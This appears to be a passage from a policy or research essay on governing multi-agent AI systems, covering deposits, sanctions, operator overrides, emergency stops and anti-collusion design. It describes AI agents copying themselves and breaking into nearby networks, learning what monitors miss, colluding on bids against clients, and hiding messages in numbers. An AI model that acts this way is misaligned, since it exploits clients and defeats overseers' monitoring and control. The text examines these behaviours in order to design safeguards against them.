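Arbel and colleagues distinguish two identification tasks: linking each action to a responsible person or company, and telling the agents themselves apart so that a sanction reaches the one whose goals led to the harm. Both can be hard. In their opening story, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, investigators find that someone's agent broke into nearby networks, but some of the agents no longer exist and nobody recognizes the one that approved the plan.

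Punishing the underlying model is too broad because it would also hit the "innocent" instances that other people are using, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out. If the punishment instead covers only a single copy, it is too narrow, because the copy's owner can start another. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1" with one per cent of its parameters changed.

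The database scheme avoids most of this by attaching the deposit and the record to the firm. Each agent signs its work with the firm's key, and the firm is responsible for what every copy does. But a firm can also try to return under a new name, which limits the cost of a sanction to the cost of a new identity. If a firm could withdraw its deposit at any time and register again for 15, a fine of 40 would deter no better than a fine of 15. The operator should therefore keep a departing firm's deposit until the program has checked its last parts, and should require the full deposit from newcomers.

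When a firm retrains an agent that broke the rules, it may be unclear whether it is still the same agent. The firm may have fixed it, or may only claim to have. Probation in the database scheme works without settling this, because the agent regains good standing by producing four sound parts, whatever the firm has changed. The same checks should follow any major update, since the old version earned the good record.

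Sanctions can also serve as training data. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training agents on the cases and penalties that a governance graph produces. This might teach an agent to follow the rules, but it might also teach the agent what the Oracle fails to detect. Idowu and colleagues warn of an arms race between agents and the programs that monitor them. Random checks by people, using tests that aren't in the training data, would help show which of these the agent has learned.

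### Operators who can override the rules

An agent can't bind itself if its owner can rewrite its instructions, and a program can't bind the operator who maintains it. In the governance-graph experiment, each run began with fixed rules and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change to them, but an operator could still issue more lenient rules for the next run.

In the database scheme, the operator gains nothing by cancelling a fine unless the careless firm offers it a bribe, which could be as high as 40. Three measures would make such a deal unattractive. First, a separate company can hold the deposits and run the payment program. Ciliberto and colleagues propose this for the Airlock, where both sides would verify the software before signing. Second, rule changes can apply only to breaches that happen at least four weeks later, so that no change can serve as a pardon. Third, the operator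 can lodge its own deposit, from which the other four firms receive 40 if it cancels a fine without a successful appeal. The operator would then lose as much as the careless firm saves, so no bribe could leave both better off.

People still need to be able to stop the agents in an emergency, and Idowu and colleagues include a human "kill switch" in their proposals. An operator who can halt the work doesn't also need the power to return deposits. If a shutdown freezes the deposits, the operator can respond quickly to an emergency without being able to waive any agent's penalty.

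### When the agents' cooperation is the problem

Agents can also cooperate against the people they work for. Suppose the client asks the same five agents to bid for an extra job each week. The job costs 40 to do, and the client would pay up to 100. If the agents competed, the price would fall to about 40. Instead they all bid 100 and take turns to win, which earns each firm an average of 12 a week. An agent that bids slightly less than the others wins the job at once and earns almost 60. To prevent this, the agents threaten a price war in which nobody makes a profit, and in this case the designer wants the threat to fail.

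Renegotiation theory suggests letting the agents talk after one of them undercuts the others. All five would prefer to skip the price war and return to bidding 100. If they expect to do so, undercutting goes unpunished, so each of them undercuts and the price falls.

This works only if the agents have no punishment that benefits the punishers. The punishers could order the offender to stop bidding for a few weeks, which would raise their average from 12 to 15, but the offender could ignore the order and undercut them again. Two patient firms that choose quantities, as in the Cournot duopoly, do have such a punishment, so talk may not break up collusion in markets like the one in the governance-graph experiment.

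The tools that protect honest cooperation can also protect a cartel. If each of the five agents could deposit 60 with an escrow program, an agent that undercut the others would forfeit more than the 48 it gained, and the others would refuse to return the money. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that commitments can sustain harmful coordination, and suggest requiring approval or disclosure for some contracts before an Airlock enforces them. A designer who fears collusion should be especially reluctant to let competing agents pay one another.

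Experiments with people also give reason for caution. In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, students who could talk again after someone cheated forgave more cheating but also colluded more, perhaps because they feared reproach. Andersson and Wengström found the opposite with more limited messages. A designer who wanted to rely on renegotiation would therefore let agents exchange only price proposals, and only after someone had cheated. Even then, agents may hide other messages in the numbers. Free chat from the start is the worst choice if it helps AI agents collude as much as it helped the students. Nobody has yet tested whether AI agents would forgive one another or whether reproach would restrain them.

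Preventing agents from communicating does not fully prevent collusion either. The firms in the governance-graph experiment divided the market without communicating, and agents that can't talk can't agree to call off a price war, which can make the threat of one more credible. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving bidders changing pseudonyms, so that they can't form stable partnerships or single out a defector to punish. The operator would keep a private record of which agent is using each pseudonym, because its own sanctions depend on tracking agents over time.

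Leniency weakens the colluders' threat to retaliate more directly. In human cartels, the first member to confess often escapes punishment by the authorities. Idowu and colleagues describe a version that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing programs, which protects the first defector from the other members. If an agent cuts its price and the others retaliate, the platform replaces the agent's lost income. In the bidding example, the operator would guarantee the usual 12 a week to the first agent that undercut the rest, for as long as the price war lasted. That agent would keep its gain of 48 whether or not the others forgave it. Every agent would then want to be first, so the price should fall without the operator paying anything.

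The operator would have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition, since both look like a series of low bids. Agents might also take turns colluding and defecting to collect the guarantee, so the guarantee should be no larger than needed to break the cartel.
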